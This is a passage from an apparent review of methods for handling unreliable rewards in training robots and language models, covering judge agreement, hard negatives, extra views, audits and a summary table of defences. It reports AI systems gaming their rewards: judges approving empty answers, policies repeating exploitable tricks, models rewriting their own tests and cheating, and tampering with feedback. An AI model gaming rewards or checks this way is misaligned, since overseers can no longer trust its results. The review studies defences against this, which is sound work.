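Now suppose Bo and Cy both look only at the side view and always give the same answer. They are still right 70% of the time, and Ada is still right 95% of the time. Ada still agrees with each of them 68% of the time, but Bo and Cy now agree on every photograph. The same equations give J = 1 for Bo and Cy and 0.36 for Ada.

The method therefore estimates that Bo and Cy, who share a mistake, are always right and that Ada, the best judge, is right only 68% of the time. Whenever Ada disagrees with both of them, the method uses their answer, although Ada is right in 89% of those cases. More photographs would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

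The same problem arises when one judge answers repeatedly. Wang and colleagues estimate error rates by combining repeated observations of the same situation into a best guess at the true reward, then counting how often individual observations differ from it. This works for random errors but misses consistent ones. If an owner mistakenly approved the same teetering book ten times out of ten, the estimated error rate for that book would be zero.

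Some newer methods try to model the shared causes of mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, one such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and stopped two phrases from fooling the combined judges. But in Kohli's experiment with nine language models, better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Neither study used the combined votes to train a policy.

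### Looking harder at likely false approvals

All these methods try to learn more from existing answers. The alternative is to collect better evidence where a false approval would do the most harm.

#### Hard negative examples

A *hard negative* is a failure that looks like a success. In *PAKT*, the researchers deliberately recorded such failures before training each of their success classifiers. For a robot that inserts computer memory, these included modules that were only partly inserted, seated unevenly or touching the wrong slot. Each classifier learned from about 3,000 failure images and 1,500 success images taken by cameras on the robot's wrist.

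The hard negatives reportedly reduced false positives and made the reward considerably more reliable. The size of the benefit is unknown because the study included no comparison with a classifier trained without them.

The study in which a language model used as a judge approved empty answers provides more direct evidence. Gupta and Joshi report that the researchers then trained the judge to reject the tricks they had found. The average number of false approvals during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. But a further search found new tricks that the improved judges approved 9% to 31% of the time.

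This suggests that hard negatives work best if the designer keeps adding them as the policy changes. Asking the person about the highest-rated states adds them automatically when the person's answers are right. Otherwise, they have to come from someone who knows that a convincing picture shows a failure, perhaps because they put the book in that position themselves.

#### Extra views

A second camera can reveal failures that are invisible in the first camera's picture. Adding a second view also illustrates why J is an incomplete measure of quality. Suppose a result counts as approved only if the owner says yes to both a side view and a front view. If a = m = 0.1 for each view and errors are independent, the combined false approval rate is 0.01 and the false rejection rate is 0.19.

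Adding the second view leaves J at 0.8, but an approval now multiplies the odds of success by 81 instead of 9. If false approvals are the main danger, this is a major improvement that J doesn't reflect.

The benefit depends on the cameras missing different things. PAKT's two cameras are both mounted on the robot's wrist, so they move together.

#### Auditing a sample

The owner could also walk over to the shelf and check some of the approved results in person. Suppose one policy really shelves the book 80% of the time and the owner judges all of its results correctly, so it earns 0.8 per attempt. Another leaves every book on the front edge, where it earns 1. If the owner checks a random share r of approvals, and each false approval discovered this way earns −P instead of 1, the second policy earns

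1 − r(1 + P)

With P = 0, the owner has to check more than 20% of approvals to make the trick less rewarding than shelving the book. With P = 9, checking just over 2% is enough on average, although the robot may repeat the trick many times before the first penalty.

When an audit finds a mislabeled photograph, the designer should also find and relabel similar ones. Otherwise, a goal model trained on 49 approvals of teetering books and one corrected label will still rate such books at about 0.98.

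Occasional accurate checks had limited success in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi report that when a perfect check was used at every tenth training step, learning that would otherwise have plateaued was delayed instead. Preventing a collapse required a perfect check at every second step, and even then the model kept using the word that the faulty check rewarded.

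Which answers are checked can matter as much as how many. In another study in the review, a language model trained on labels from the majority vote among its own answers. Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. A random sample is still useful for estimating the judge's overall false approval rate, which deliberately chosen cases would overstate. A designer could divide the checks between the two.

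For the robot, approvals that two views disagree about would be good candidates for a deliberate check. So would types of result that have suddenly become common, because once a result is wrongly approved, the policy will start to repeat it.

### Which errors have researchers tested?

Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to handle random, patterned and exploitable errors together. The evidence for each defence against exploitable false approvals came from only one policy, judge or task.

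The table also includes the remedies from earlier sections and one more method from the review, for models that can rewrite their own tests. This method detects a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts and reduces the reward when that pattern is strong. With this method, the share of attempts in which the model cheated fell from 99.9% to 24.9%.

A dash means that none of the studies described here tested that combination. "People" marks tests in which people gave the feedback.

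| Method | Random errors | Patterned errors | Shaped answers | Answers the agent influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards with fixed error rates | Helped | Helped with rejections based on format; failed when labels matched the model's mistakes | – | – |
| Use only verdicts that meet a reliability standard | Beat correction | Beat correction slightly when checkers made related mistakes | – | – |
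| Filter or reverse suspect labels | Helped | Mixed; often worse than no filter | – | – |
| Estimate error rates for each example | – | Helped with simulated errors | – | – |
| Estimate reliability from agreement or repeated answers | Helped | Mixed results for judges with shared mistakes; no policy training | – | – |
| Add hard negatives | – | Prevented collapses, but new tricks still worked | – | – |
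| Add accurate checks during training | – | Delayed or prevented collapse, but the trick persisted | – | – |
| Keep updating the success classifier | – | Helped after changes of scene (people) | – | – |
| Return other objects to their starting positions before scoring | – | Removed nearly all the extra wrong-drawer failures | – | – |
| Model how the person teaches | – | – | Helped (people) | – |
| Add depth cues to the picture | – | – | – | Stopped the fake grasp (people) |
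| Decoupled approval | – | – | – | Reduced tampering |
| MONA | – | – | – | Prevented multi-step tricks |
| Reduce rewards for internal signs of a shortcut | – | – | – | Reduced cheating |
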